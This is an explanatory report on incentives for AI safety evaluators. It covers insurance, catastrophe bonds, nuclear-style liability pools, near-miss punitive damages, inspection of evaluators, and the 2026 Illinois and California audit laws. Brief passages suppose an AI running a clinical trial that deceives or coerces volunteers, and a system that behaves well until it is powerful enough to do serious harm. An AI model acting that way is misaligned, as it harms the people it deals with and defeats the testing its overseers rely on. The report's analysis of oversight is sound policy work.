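The EU's AI Act already requires some evaluators to be insured. Article 31 applies to "notified bodies", organizations that national authorities approve to check products against EU rules. TÜV Rheinland was acting as one when it certified PIP's breast implants. Under the Act, a notified body must carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless its member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself. The article does not specify an amount.

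This duty concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that depends mainly on how people use a system. Notified bodies assess AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, and in some cases biometric systems such as facial recognition. Developers of most other high-risk systems can do the assessment themselves. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately and does not require a notified body to assess them, so an evaluator testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities would not need this insurance.

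### Catastrophe bonds

Ordinary insurers may not want to cover the largest claims. Cunningham (2007), in *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk*, proposed that audit firms get this cover from investors by issuing catastrophe bonds, which insurers already used for hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate company, usually offshore, sells the bonds and puts the proceeds into safe investments. If the specified catastrophe does not occur within a set period, investors get their money back with a high rate of interest. If it does, some or all of their money goes to the covered firm.

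In Cunningham's Deloitte example, investors would put up $250 million for a year and earn 7 percentage points more than LIBOR, then the standard rate for loans between banks. If a single lawsuit over a failed audit cost Deloitte more than $500 million, the investors would cover the excess, up to $250 million. Deloitte would still have a strong reason to avoid such lawsuits because it would have to pay the first $500 million itself.

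Investors would demand a higher interest rate on the bonds from a firm with a worse record, and Cunningham expects them to ask for information that audit firms usually keep private about past lawsuits and settlements. The bonds could also help a large audit firm survive. Talley expected partners to close a firm once its losses reached a certain level, and an extra $250 million might sometimes keep losses below that level.

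For the example evaluator, the same bond would cost about $17.5 million a year beyond what the safe investments earned, most of its $20 million in revenue. The evaluator would gain almost nothing from the cover, since a claim would ruin it long before reaching $500 million, so it would have no financial reason to issue the bond unless a law or a client required it.

Investors would also need a way to tell whether an evaluator was careful. For hurricanes and earthquakes, specialist firms estimate the risk from large databases of past disasters, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes that AI evaluators missed. Cunningham suggests that payment could instead depend on an industry-wide total, such as American audit firms together owing more than $2 billion in a year. A firm would then find it harder to influence the payment through how it settles its own lawsuits, but the interest rate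 would depend less on that firm's own care.

### Evaluators that decline the riskiest systems

An evaluator with more to lose also has more reason to refuse dangerous work. With $50 million at stake, the example evaluator would refuse an engagement that carried more than a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything. With $2 billion at stake, the limit would be 0.0125 percent, or one in 8,000. The evaluator would need to charge about $9.75 million more to accept a 0.5 percent chance of losing $2 billion.

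Independent assessment is most valuable for the riskiest systems. To keep auditors from declining to assess them, Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbours" to protect auditors and safety researchers who follow established good practice. To qualify, an auditor would have to test in good faith under disclosed rules, report problems responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. In any later dispute, the auditor would have to show that it had met these conditions.

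The safe harbours would also stop developers from suspending the accounts of people doing legitimate tests. Developers could provide much of this protection without a law, by publishing what testing they permit and promising not to retaliate against people who find problems.

Brundage and colleagues insist that a safe harbour must not create a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harms the audit was supposed to cover. This could happen if a court excused the developer because it had passed an audit while the law also protected the auditor. If victims could recover nothing from either company, neither would have a legal reason to prevent the harm. Brundage and colleagues are also wary of laws that would shield developers from liability in return for submitting to an audit, and warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost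 everyone worse off.

A conditional safe harbour, like a negligence rule, works only as well as the standard it sets. If the standard covered only record keeping and the security of the test environment, an evaluator could meet it and still skip most of the search for rare dangers. The safe harbour could therefore lead evaluators to take on the riskiest systems without giving them enough reason to examine those systems thoroughly.

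### Putting the money behind the developer

Since evaluators have so little to lose, it might be better for them to work for someone with more at stake. Cunningham discusses such an arrangement for financial audits, called financial statement insurance. A company insures its accounts, and the insurer, which must pay if they are wrong, hires the auditor. The auditor then no longer depends on the company it examines for its next contract.

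Another option is to make the developer pay for an evaluator's mistakes. Shavell gives the example of holding a general contractor liable for harm caused by a small company working on its project. The general contractor then has a reason to insist on more care, provided it can observe the small company's work. If developers were liable for damage done during outside hacking tests, victims could collect from companies much richer than Irregular, and developers would have more reason to check the test environment. However, Shavell cites research suggesting that companies in this position may reduce their capital to avoid paying.

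American nuclear power is the main precedent for putting more money behind an industry that could cause a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of commercial reactors responsible for all damage to the public from a nuclear accident, up to a limit. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money comes from two layers of insurance:

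| Layer | How it works | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Every reactor site carries a policy | $500 million per site |
| Contributions after an accident | Owners of 95 reactors each pay up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | Owners may have to contribute 5 percent more | About $0.8 billion |
| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The private insurance costs an average of about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay into the second layer only if an accident causes more than $500 million of damage. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded both layers, Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the law does not specify a source for that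 money.

The second layer gives owners a reason to care about safety at each other's plants. If an accident cost the public $10 billion, insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the remaining $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. An owner with one reactor would pay the same $100 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's. The owner of the damaged plant would also lose the plant, so it would still have more reason than the others to prevent the accident. But it would pay far less toward the public's losses than if it were liable for the full $10 billion.

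Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how nuclear companies monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The insurers also send specialized engineers to inspect plants.

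The insurance scheme is not the only reason for this. Trout also mentions peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the constant threat of stricter regulation. The scheme's second layer has never paid out. The costliest American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, less than the $140 million available from private insurers. The scheme did get money quickly to families who had to leave their homes, but nobody knows how well it would work after an accident costing billions.

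### Trout's version for AI developers

Trout proposed a similar arrangement for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A developer would be strictly liable for the harm up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that a limit well above what developers could afford on their own would not reduce what they pay. He doubts that setting the limit much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, although it would raise premiums.

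The developer would also be the only party that victims could sue. Trout proposes this to reduce litigation and keep premiums affordable, but it would presumably protect outside evaluators too. They would then have less reason to decline to evaluate dangerous systems. But they would also lose any incentive to be careful that came from fear of being sued by victims, and their remaining incentive would depend on their reputation with whoever hired them.

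If the insurer hired the evaluator, it would want careful work, because it would have to pay for any catastrophe the evaluator missed. A developer that hired the evaluator to get a lower premium would benefit from a favourable report, accurate or not. Compulsory insurance for developers could therefore encourage strict or lenient evaluations, depending on who chose the evaluator.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

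In a 2025 article, Trout argues that insurance works as a form of regulation when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can reduce losses by charging riskier customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, partly because managers are especially likely to underestimate these catastrophes.

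Trout does not expect a suitable market to appear by itself. He recommends that the law require a few major developers to buy insurance from a single specialized insurer against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual that the developers own together. He would not allow a developer to use only a "captive", an insurance company that it owns, because it could then satisfy the requirement largely by moving its own money from one subsidiary to another. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the article.

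Schwarcz and Wolff are much less optimistic because they conclude that cyber insurers often helped companies limit their legal liability without making attacks less likely. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge in ransomware claims forced these insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Even the insurers' own claims records often did not show which safeguards a victim had been using, partly because the lawyers overseeing an investigation did not always want this recorded. An AI evaluator's insurer might similarly advise it to write down less about what it found, which would make its work harder to check.

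Part of the disagreement is about competition. Cyber insurers that asked too many questions risked losing customers to less demanding rivals. Trout's single insurer would not have this problem because developers would have to buy from it. It might overcharge them, so he suggests regulating premiums or using a mutual.

A single insurer would still have to know what makes an AI system safer. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argues that when past losses are too rare to set prices from, insurers instead study how an accident could happen, as nuclear insurers do. That would be harder for AI, whose failures are less well understood than a reactor's. Schwarcz and Wolff note that people agree on little about which AI safeguards work, beyond general ideas such as audits and testing. The insurance requirement for Texas oil producers appears to have improved their behaviour, but their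 insurers could learn from records of many ordinary spills and violations.

Brundage and colleagues take a middle position, expecting insurance to be most useful for the risks of deploying and using AI systems and less useful for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might therefore judge quite well whether a company's AI agent is likely to mishandle payments, but have little basis for pricing the harms that most worry frontier evaluators.

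### Making developers pay for each other

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", under which, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it could not fully pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. He modelled this on American state guaranty funds, which draw on other insurers when one fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from the computing power it used, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

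In the earlier example, the developer worth $500 million had too little to lose to justify paying for a thorough evaluation. Under Friedman's proposal, its competitors would owe the remaining $9.5 billion after a $10 billion catastrophe, so the evaluation would save them $9.5 million together on average. With four competitors sharing the liability equally, each would save about $2.4 million, so any one of them would have reason to pay the extra $1 million alone.

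But they would need access to the developer's system, and the developer might not want rivals to choose who tests it. A rival could also gain commercially from tests that delay a competing product. Friedman expects developers to reach safety agreements with each other, some of which might include outside audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law to make this easier. His proposal does not require developers to hire evaluators, and they might reduce their shared risk in other ways, such as by developing safety tools together.

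Developers might take less care if they expected their competitors to pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to make competitors contribute only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that it still loses everything it has. He acknowledges that this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, or let a less careful competitor acquire its technology. Requiring competitors to contribute earlier would avoid this but would need other safeguards, such as treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

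### Fees for harms that nobody could pay for

Some catastrophes might cost more than the whole industry could pay. For these, Trout proposed in 2024 that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee in advance each time they train a powerful model. The fee would reflect the estimated risk, so developers would have a reason to reduce that risk even if nobody could sue them afterwards. Like damages for near-misses, this incentive would not depend on a developer's ability to pay after a catastrophe.

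If training a model created a 1 percent chance of a $16 trillion loss, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $160 billion. Few developers could pay that, since it is more than the roughly $107 billion that Anthropic raised around its flotation. If the risk estimate were right, preventing the training run might be the best result. If the true risk were a hundredth of the estimate, the correct fee would be only $1.6 billion.

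Trout would base the estimates on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, he would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own estimate and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their estimate proves more common than the group predicted. In theory, respondents who expect enough others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk to lower their fees, so the government might ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

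The survey could reward honesty without making the estimates accurate, since experts can sincerely disagree or all be wrong. The wording of the questions would matter too. One of Trout's sample questions is about the chance of disaster from any AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on that answer, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one using the same computing power. Trout makes a similar criticism of the indemnity fees the government once charged nuclear plants. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave owners little reason to run their plants more safely.

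The fees would encourage better evaluation only if they depended on evaluators' findings. Even then, developers would prefer reports that lowered their fees, so the government would need to choose the evaluators or check their work. Trout recommends spending the fee revenue on public purposes, including safety research that developers had chosen to support with their own money. He does not propose using it specifically to pay for outside evaluations.

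### How the pools compare with the harms

The table compares the money in these schemes with Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion of damage and COVID-19's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the American liability limit would be $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site released radiation together, as happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That disaster has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports that the service cites.

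| Source of money | Amount | Share of Katrina's damage | Share of COVID-19's US cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example evaluator's bond | $50 million | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| Cunningham's catastrophe bond | $250 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Price-Anderson, one reactor | $16.3 billion | 13% | 0.1% |
| Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one developer | About $20 billion | 16% | 0.1% |
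| Price-Anderson, three reactors | $47.8 billion | 38% | 0.3% |
| The level above which Trout doubts that a higher limit would increase care | $200 billion | 160% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined valuations | About $3 trillion | 2,400% | 19% |

The last row roughly indicates how much money shared residual liability might make available, and Google and Meta would add to it. But victims could collect much less, partly because a catastrophe caused by one developer would probably reduce confidence in the others and lower their share prices just when they had to pay. The nuclear industry has a similar weakness. Owners would need money from their remaining reactors to pay for an accident, but an accident can also close those reactors, as when Japan temporarily shut down all of its reactors after Fukushima.

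A pool the size of Price-Anderson's could cover the example's $10 billion catastrophe in full, so whoever was responsible for the pool would have a strong reason to pay for thorough testing. But lowering the probability of a harm on the scale of COVID-19 by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $16 billion to society and only about $16 million to the pool.

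## Checks that do not wait for a catastrophe

In the running example, a lax evaluator has only a 0.05 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that someone then traces to its work. At those odds, thorough testing pays for itself only if the evaluator has at least $2 billion at stake. A regulator that can't increase what the evaluator stands to lose could instead raise the chance of a penalty, by punishing poor work whether or not anything goes wrong.

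### Inspecting the evaluators

If lax work saves the evaluator $1 million and discovery costs it the whole $50 million bond, thorough work is more profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 2 percent. This threshold does not depend on the size of the harm, because the evaluator loses the bond for skipping tests, whether or not any harm follows.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit body that Congress created after Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The new body would set standards for evaluators, check compliance, and grant or revoke accreditation. It could respond to serious violations by fining evaluators or referring them to the authorities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could inspect an evaluator by, for example, having a second auditor repeat the work with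 the same access.

Suppose the oversight body repeats one of the example evaluator's 20 engagements each year, chosen at random. To deter lax work, it would have to catch slightly more than 40 percent of the lax evaluations it repeats. At 40 percent, an evaluator that was lax once would face a 5 percent chance of having that engagement repeated, and so a 2 percent chance of discovery. An evaluator that was lax all year would save $20 million, but the repeat would certainly be of a lax evaluation, and a 40 percent chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $20 million.

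This is cheap compared with making the evaluator richer. If a repeat costs $750,000, as much as the original work, the expense averages $37,500 per engagement. Raising enough capital to put $2 billion at stake would cost about $4.9 million per engagement.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. The table shows how likely discovery must be to cancel out a saving of $1 million.

| Result of discovery | Loss to the evaluator | Chance of discovery needed |
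|---|---|---|
| All clients leave for good | $50 million | 2% |
| Surplus falls from $5 million to $1 million a year | $40 million | 2.5% |
| A fifth of the business leaves | $10 million | 10% |
| A fine, with no loss of business | $3 million | 33% |
| A smaller fine, with no loss of business | $500,000 | Even certainty is not enough |

Revoking accreditation would destroy the whole bond only if clients had to use accredited evaluators, or chose to. The regulator would also have to be willing to revoke accreditation even when few other evaluators were available.

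Inspectors can also condemn good work. Two careful evaluators may disagree about a system because they tried different tests or interpreted the same results differently. Suppose inspectors repeated one job in 20 and wrongly condemned 10 percent of the careful work they checked. A careful evaluator would then face a 0.5 percent chance of losing its bond on each job. The average loss would be $250,000 per job, which is its entire surplus, so it would gain nothing by staying in the industry.

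A milder penalty does not solve this problem. Deterring lax work requires an expected penalty at least $1 million higher than the one for careful work, and careful evaluators can bear an expected penalty of only $250,000 at current fees. Inspectors must therefore be at least five times as likely to condemn lax work as careful work, however large the fine. Nobody knows whether inspectors of AI evaluations could distinguish lax from careful work that well. Brundage and colleagues want funders to support research on a closely related question, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

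### What inspectors would need

Inspectors can fault an evaluator only for falling short of some standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, standards that are too rigid may reduce audits to box-ticking, while standards that are too loose let developers shop for favourable opinions and auditors cut corners. AI also changes within months, whereas standards usually take years to revise. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods change.

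The standard would also have to require more testing for more dangerous systems. Inspection gives an evaluator no financial reason to exceed the standard, so if the standard required the same tests for a system that could cause $10 billion in harm and one that could cause $10 trillion, the evaluator would run the same tests on both. Inspectors would also have to examine the search for rare dangers itself. In an earlier example, an evaluator paid for the checks that prevent visible mistakes but saved $500,000 by skipping that search. A 1 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter this, but inspectors who looked only at record keeping and security would never discover it.

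Repeating an evaluation also requires access to the system. The developer may have changed or withdrawn the system by the time an inspector arrives, so the developer would need to keep a copy of the version the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the work. They also recommend "pre-registration", in which an auditor writes down its questions and criteria for success before seeing any results. This would make it harder for an evaluator to relax a test after the developer had failed it.

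Finding competent inspectors may be the hardest part, since many of the few qualified people work for competitors of the evaluator under inspection. A rival might be harsh to win business, or lenient because it expects its own inspection next. Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of the big AI developers founded and largely staff many of the leading evaluators, and that it is reasonable to suppose many of them still have friends and shares in those companies. An inspector from the same group could have the same ties to developers.

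Brundage and colleagues prefer that the oversight body be a private non-profit with government backing, partly because it could pay more than a government department. They suggest training academic researchers to take part in audits, which would widen the pool of auditors. They would appoint many of the body's board members from outside both AI and auditing to keep the industry from controlling it, and would let several governments appoint and remove members so that no single government has control.

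They concede that all this may take time, because it needs new laws. Until then, they want developers, investors, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public reports on audit quality, published at least every three months. An evaluator that did badly in a report could lose clients, but only if the clients wanted better work.

### Damages for near-misses

Small accidents can also reveal large risks. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough willing volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, argues that the developer was lucky, because it presumably thought the system was safe and might have discovered the system's true behaviour in a far more destructive way.

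Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe, because no court could collect them after the worst ones. When a system causes a harm the developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the same system might have caused. Across all such cases, the developer's payments would roughly equal the catastrophic harm it should have expected.

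Each injured person, or plaintiff, would receive punitive damages of

*N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the harm to this plaintiff, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the system, so *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ is the plaintiff's share. *E*ₚ compares how much precautions reduce the catastrophic risk with how much they reduce this type of injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

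Suppose a system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so *N* is $10 billion. It also causes $50 million of smaller harms, including $5 million to one plaintiff. If this plaintiff's injury has an average connection with the catastrophic risk, the plaintiff receives a tenth of *N*, or $1 billion. If the connection is weaker, with *E*ₚ at 0.2 and the average at 0.5, the award falls to $400 million.

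To reduce the bill much, a developer would have to make a catastrophe less likely. If it halved the small harms but left that risk unchanged, the plaintiffs would still divide the same $10 billion.

Trout raises four objections. This use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would probably estimate the connection between those harms and the risk inconsistently and without using all the available information. The threat of such damages would also give developers such an unclear signal that they might see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research.

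Weil accepts part of the first objection. In his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledges that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no court has based them on harms that never happened. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but considers legislation more likely. A legislature could also announce the penalties in advance, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

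To make the estimates less arbitrary, Weil would use evaluations. Some would test whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe, and others whether it would try. Juries would hear the results from expert witnesses. This should help with the third objection, but current tests can rule out very little, and two experts could easily give estimates of *N* that differ by a factor of 100. In the example, the developer would then owe either $10 billion or $100 million.

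The proposal could also lead developers to suppress the warning signs. When a reader raised this, Weil acknowledged "a potential Goodhart problem", meaning that companies might eliminate the small accidents a court can see without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to the connection between the two. That removes most of the reward for preventing only some of the small harms. But a developer that prevented all of them would pay nothing, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely, because there would be no plaintiff.

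A developer could also avoid looking for harms or keep quiet about them. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when someone successfully sues a developer over an incident it had not discovered and disclosed. This would make silence riskier, but only for incidents that victims trace to the developer without its disclosure.

Weil also concedes that his framework would work poorly if developers expected near-misses to be rare. It can deter a large disaster only if more likely small accidents have the same causes. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do serious damage would cause no earlier accidents for courts to punish.

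Near-miss damages can also exceed the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a judgment it cannot pay may take even greater risks before the trial, hoping to earn enough to survive. For an AI developer, that might mean releasing a more powerful system sooner.

Weil would impose these damages on those who create and deploy AI systems, and they would affect evaluators mainly through the evidence evaluators provide. *N* is what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had or should have had. A developer hoping to lower this estimate with a reassuring report would have a weak defence if a court found that it should have commissioned better tests. This risk would give the developer more reason to hire a thorough evaluator.

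If a law applied similar damages to evaluators, they would still have no more than $50 million to lose in the example, but near-misses happen more often than catastrophes. If a lax evaluation raised the chance of a near-miss by 4 percentage points, and half of these incidents were traced to the evaluator and cost it everything, it would expect to lose $1 million. Near-misses would therefore have to be 40 times as common as the catastrophes that thorough testing prevents. Inspections can create the same 2 percent chance of a penalty before anyone is hurt.

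### Penalties for individuals

Limited liability protects the owners' personal wealth, so a law could make the people responsible for poor work pay for it themselves. Ramakrishnan proposes making a developer's officers and directors personally liable if the developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not employed competent, independent outsiders to look for such risks. He suggests similar liability if the developer had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that would probably have prevented the harm.

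This could lead directors to hire evaluators they might not otherwise hire. They would also have some reason to choose credible ones, because an evaluator that a court later judged incompetent or dependent on the developer would not protect them. But a director could meet the requirement by hiring a good evaluator and giving it too little time and money to do the work well.

Applying the same approach to evaluators would add little if it took effect only after a catastrophe. In an earlier example, five partners each had $10 million outside the firm. Making them personally liable would double what the evaluator and its owners could lose, from $50 million to $100 million. The gain from a thorough evaluation would also double, from $25,000 to $50,000, but being thorough would still cost an extra $1 million.

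Personal penalties deter more when combined with inspection. Suppose a manager would earn an extra $50,000 from a lax evaluation. With a 0.05 percent chance of punishment after a catastrophe, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing $100 million to deter the manager. If inspections created a 2 percent chance of discovery, a penalty as bad as losing $2.5 million would be enough. Losing the right to work as an evaluator might be that bad for someone midway through a well-paid career.

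The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose. It works better against deliberate lies than against lack of effort, because prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. An evaluator that never ran a test can say it thought the test unnecessary. Criminal cases can also be slow, as in the Brumadinho investigation.

Severe personal penalties could drive careful people out of the work. A tester who might go to prison for an honest mistake would have reason to refuse to test the riskiest systems, or to write down as little as possible. Limiting the penalties to people who falsify results or claim to have run tests they did not run would reduce this danger. Inspectors would then be left to decide how hard testers should search.

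### Public evaluators

A government institute has no profits to protect, so its staff do not become richer by skipping tests. They may still skip them because the budget is too small or because nobody would notice.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, drew on nine auditing regimes in other industries to ask who should evaluate advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are costly to verify. Public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this work. They think private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at tests that only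 require using the model.

That division places public evaluators roughly where private ones have the weakest incentives, in the search for rare, extreme dangers.

Public evaluators have their own reasons to be lenient. A minister who wants an AI company to invest in the country may not welcome a report that delays its next product. A government that uses the company's models in its armed forces also has an interest in the result. An institute that displeases its minister could lose its budget, just as a private evaluator could lose a client. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and speed to carry out the evaluations.

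Public and private evaluators could check each other, since they depend on different people. A public institute could provide the 2 percent chance of discovery by repeating a few private evaluations each year, without testing every system itself. A private evaluator that published its methods could expose an institute that had been lenient with a favoured company. Both would still need the developer to give them access, by law or by agreement.

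### The audit laws of 2026

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The Illinois law is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The California laws are SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026 (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 (legislature's digest in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| Law | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who can act against a poor auditor | What the auditor can lose | Key date |
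|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must, every year | Unclear; the attorney general enforces the act | Unclear | Audits begin 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency | State designation | Procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Government Operations Agency, or the attorney general on referral | Registration, and with it the right to sell covered audits | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |

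Illinois does the most to create demand for independent audits. It is the only state that requires them of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Payment cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

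These rules address access and some conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Without a settled standard for how auditors should search for dangers, it will also be hard to show that one fell short.

The audit is also limited in scope. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as covering the developer's compliance with the section on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An auditor could correctly report that a company had followed its framework, even if the framework required too few tests. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Readers will learn the auditor's conclusions but probably not enough to judge the audit.

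Before the governor signed the bill, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that only the attorney general could enforce its civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and that it gave private citizens no new right to sue. Even if such a penalty could fall on an auditor, it would deter the example evaluator only if the chance of discovery was above 33 percent. The auditor would worry more about whether the developer would hire it again the following year, and that worry could make it more lenient.

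California's SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called "independent verification organizations". The Government Operations Agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an organization's approval. These procedures must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the organization's competence. An evaluator that skipped tests could therefore lose its approval before anyone was harmed, as the inspection argument requires.

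The law does not provide for fines or require the agency to repeat any evaluations. Approved organizations must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarizes their methods and discloses changes in their funding and governance. The disclosures could reveal a new conflict of interest, but a summary of methods would show little about how carefully the staff applied them.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The law does not require any developer to use one, so an evaluator that lost approval would lose only the business that approval had brought. If that business were worth a fifth of the example evaluator's bond, the chance of discovery would have to be above 10 percent. Developers do have one legal reason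 to want an approved audit. If someone sues them over a harm, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That limit avoids the broad shield from liability that Brundage and colleagues warned against.

Auditors have more to lose under AB 1405. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules. The law also bars auditors from punishing employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate. Complaints are a good way to catch an evaluator that hides results, since some of its staff will know. They are less likely to reveal a search that was too short, because the staff may not realize it was too short or may disagree about how long it should have been.

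AB 1405 may not cover the tests that matter most here. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, a private test of whether a new model can build a weapon might not count. AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions, and California's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

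The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year for registration alone. That would pay for about 7 to 13 repeated evaluations at $750,000 each. The agency may adopt regulations reasonably necessary to carry out AB 1405, but it is unclear whether these could include random repeats.

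OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors provide more access than these laws do, but do much less to ensure that anyone inspects the assessors themselves. OpenAI might drop an assessor that disappointed it, whether the work was careless or uncomfortably thorough. The company could make the arrangement more credible by letting two assessors examine the same question separately and publish both answers.
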